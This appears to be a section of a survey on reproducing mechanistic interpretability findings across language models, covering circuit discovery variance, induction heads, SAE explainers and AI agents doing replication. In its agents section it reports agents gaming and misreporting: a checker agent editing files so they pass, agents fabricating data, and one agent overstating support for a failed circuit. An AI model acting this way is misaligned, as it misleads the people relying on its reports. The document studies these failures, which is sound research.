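In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem for automatic circuit discovery. They gave a copying task to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each sequence had five random tokens, a target token, ten more random tokens and then the first five again. The model had to predict the target next. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training text.

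They found the circuits with an algorithm called ACDC, which goes through the connections between components and discards each one whose removal hardly changes the output. They ran it three times for each of four frequency bands and one mixed condition, with fresh tokens each time. Across five models, this gave 75 circuits.

The overlap between two circuits in the same model (the number of connections in both, divided by the number in either) ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, and was slightly higher when both circuits came from the same word-frequency band. This might mean that the models handle rare and common words with partly separate circuits.

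Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the connections that ACDC had found for only one band were specialised for that band. They added these connections to the ones that appeared in every condition. The additions raised accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, so they weren't really specialised. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions gave about 99% of the full circuits' accuracy.

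Just repeating the search also changed the result. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs for the same band, yet circuits from different runs worked equally well on one another's data. ACDC seems to find one of many interchangeable circuits. Circuits found by a second algorithm, EAP-IG, had an overlap of only 0.28 to 0.60 with ACDC's, but this comparison is less informative because EAP-IG's circuits worked much worse at the same size.

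Accuracy figures from different studies may not be comparable either. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, even those the algorithm discarded. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the connections shared by all conditions, accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A low overlap between the circuits of two models is therefore little evidence that the models differ, unless it is clearly lower than the overlap between repeated runs on each model. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend doing at least three runs, keeping only the connections that most runs find, and testing whether one circuit can replace the other. That test could work between a model and a further-trained version of it, because the components keep the same numbering. It can't be applied directly to a Llama and a Qwen model, because their connections don't correspond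 one to one. For such pairs, researchers have to compare what the stable parts of each circuit do.

Some differences between circuits are real, however. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits using different wordings of the John-and-Mary task. In one set of results, the first circuit came from sentences that begin "When Mary and John" and continue with John giving something. It scored 0.87 on such sentences, but 0.54 when the first two names were swapped. A circuit found on the swapped sentences scored at least 0.93 on both orders. Someone who tried only the first order on a new release could end up with a circuit that covers just part of the task.

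Careful comparison also takes a lot of compute. Extracting the 75 Pythia circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten per circuit, and those models are far smaller than most current ones.

### Repeating a causal test in other models

Repeating a narrower test takes less work. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) first studied Qwen2.5 models on sequences whose patterns depended on a hidden context. Some attention heads, the context heads, represented which context applied, and the induction heads relied on them. The paper then repeated part of the analysis on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B and Qwen3 0.6B. In each model, it removed every head from which the context could be read with more than 85% accuracy, and removed random heads as a control. All four models had both context heads and induction heads, and the context heads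 had a causal role in each. The test carried over easily because it selected heads by a measurable property rather than by their layer or number.

A claim can also hold in newer models even when the simplest tool for demonstrating it fails. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* repeated the John-and-Mary task on three sizes of GPT-2 and on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. In every model, it found a small set of directions that, when flipped, made the model prefer the wrong name. A single direction, the difference between two averages, partly reversed the preference in GPT-2 small but hardly affected it in the other five models. A researcher who reused only the single-direction method from GPT-2 small might have concluded that the newer models work differently.

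### Ready-made scores for attention heads

Much of the first step is already done for attention heads. In June 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced data on more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' internals. The data come from running HeadVis, the tool Anthropic used to study heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the same collection of text for every model. Visitors can rank a model's heads by several scores or download the data. Lin and Chanin ranked the 192 heads in Qwen3.5 0.8B by induction score and found one that attends to earlier mentions of a species name to find how the name continues.

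For models that aren't on the site, Luger and colleagues published the code with the model-specific parts left blank. They suggest having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fill them in.

A high induction score confirms that a new model has the familiar attention pattern, and comparing heads shows which layers contain it. The score doesn't show whether a head copies what it attends to, or whether the model's predictions depend on that head. A low score doesn't rule a head out either, as Xu's former induction head in OLMoE shows.

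Scoring heads on ordinary text can still correct labels that came from a narrow task. An earlier analysis of the John-and-Mary circuit in Pythia-160M labeled head 6 of layer 2 a previous-token head. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked the head on 150 examples of more varied text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

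### Explaining one model's features with another model

Descriptions of features may also become easier to produce. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which it used to study rhyme planning in Claude Opus 4.6, include an explainer, a model trained to describe activations in words. Neuronpedia found that the explainer can sometimes describe a sparse autoencoder's latent when given the latent's direction instead of an activation. But each explainer is trained for one layer of one model, so every new release would seem to need its own.

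Zaffino (2026), in *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language*, tried to avoid this with a learned map. He fitted a ridge regression from Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma 3 27B on 1,000 sentences, holding out a fifth for testing. He then translated 45 Qwen latents into Gemma's space and had Gemma's explainer describe them, while Qwen's own explainer described the originals. He measured how similar the two descriptions of each latent were and subtracted the average similarity to descriptions of other latents. The result was 0.16, where zero would mean that the translation preserved nothing specific to the latent. It rose to 0.21 when he mixed each translated direction with an average Gemma activation, which made the input more like what the explainer usually receives.

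The descriptions can be wrong, and the errors can be hard to notice. Gemma's explainer described a latent for food and recipes as being about preparing mushrooms, and Zaffino points out that nobody would have noticed the error without Qwen's own explainer or an existing label. He also compared descriptions only with each other, not with the texts that activate the latents, and tested only one pair of models thoroughly. For now, a borrowed explainer can provide a first guess at what a latent means. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, a related tool, have not yet clearly helped AI agents that investigate other models.

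### Replication by AI agents

Much of the work of repeating an analysis is routine coding, and researchers have started to test whether AI agents can do it. Results so far suggest that agents are better at proposing explanations than at testing them.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 small transformers whose circuits were known by design. They told an agent which components made up each circuit and asked it to work out what each one did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly identified the type of role for 79% of components, and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly described the overall task for 83% of circuits. Two language models graded the written answers, and the study used the lower grade. People graded a sample and largely agreed.

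Many of the failures came when the agents tried to test their ideas. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its code ran without errors. When Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code 31 of the circuits without a fixed procedure, it ran a causal test in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the model. It still identified the overall task as often as the structured version did, so a correct answer did not show that the agent had tested anything.

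Khan and colleagues also tested the models on a circuit of ten components that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the components correctly, GPT-5.4 explained six, and Gemini 3.1 Pro explained only one. Gemini's errors often came from treating signals that merely correlate with the answer as causes of it.

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, found a similar gap with newer agents. The agents had to find the best latent for a given concept, such as Portuguese text, among 131,072 in Gemma 2 9B. The best agent's choices separated texts with the concept from other texts almost as well as experts' choices (92.9 against 98.9 out of 100). In steering, the best agent's latents scored 31.5 and the experts' scored 57.8, after correcting for the effect of random directions. Developers have released stronger models since, so current agents may do better.

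Agents may also have learned the expected result in training. Haklay and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 explain six published circuits, in models from GPT-2 to a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but Claude could also list the heads in GPT-2's John-and-Mary circuit, and what each does, without running any experiments. The researchers then mixed random noise into the agent's experimental results. Its accuracy fell substantially only once noise made up more than about 70% of the mixture, which suggests that it did use the results. Still, an agent that has memorized the GPT-2 circuit might report the same circuit in a new model on weak evidence.

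Haklay and colleagues check such explanations without a known correct answer by swapping the weights of two attention heads that supposedly do the same job. If the explanation is right, the model's predictions should hardly change. Groupings by human experts did better on this test than the agent's did on average, and both beat random groupings.

In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues reran the code of 30 finished interpretability projects. AI agents had replicated known results in ten of them and answered open questions in another ten, and people had done the remaining ten. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure. Many of these failures were coding errors, some of which the agents fixed as they worked, but other errors affected the conclusions. One agent wrote that its results strongly supported the known John-and-Mary circuit,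 even though its circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance.

The checker, itself an agent, found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had found, and 51 that they had missed. The reviewers needed 2.2 hours per project on average, while the checker usually took less than 30 minutes for projects by agents and about an hour for those by people. In early runs, it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*, an account of the company's own experience in 2025, also recommends using a second agent as a critic. Goodfire's agents had made up data when they got stuck and mistaken bugs for breakthroughs. Goodfire considers human checking the main limit on how many experiments agents can usefully run.

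None of these four studies had agents repeat one analysis across a series of new releases. Bai and colleagues came closest, because their checker also tested whether findings held in another model. But sometimes it only checked something general, such as whether the early layers had a similar function, and the human reviewers thought this was not enough.

### Testing one old claim on a new release

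After a developer publishes a new model's weights, a researcher may want to know whether the model relies on induction heads to continue repeated text.

1. State what would count as the same finding. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers need to be specific about the level at which they have identified a structure. Here, the claim is about the two-step algorithm, not about particular layers or a particular number of heads.

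2. Run the original recipe again, searching every layer. For induction, that is the test with repeated random tokens, for example 50 tokens twice in a row, with new tokens each time.

3. Compare the scores with what would occur without the mechanism. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014 on this test. An untrained copy of the model gives a baseline for the architecture itself. If the old claim is about a direction instead of heads, random directions of the same length serve as a control.

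4. Test the heads causally. Remove all the candidates together, since heads can compensate for one another, and compare the damage with that from removing equally many random heads in the same layers. Then do the same with the previous-token heads. Measure the probability of the right token as well as accuracy. An unrelated task will show whether the removal simply broke the model. If an algorithm chose the components, run it at least three times.

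5. Repeat the test on varied data, such as web pages, code and several languages. Removing the heads should do more harm where the text repeats itself than where it doesn't.

If the heads have high scores but removing them hurts performance no more than removing random heads, the new model has the attention pattern, but there is no evidence that it relies on those heads. If removing them hurts performance on random tokens but not on ordinary text, the old claim holds only for the artificial task. If the search finds no induction heads, the researcher should run the same code on a model known to have them, such as Pythia 1B, before concluding that the new model is different.
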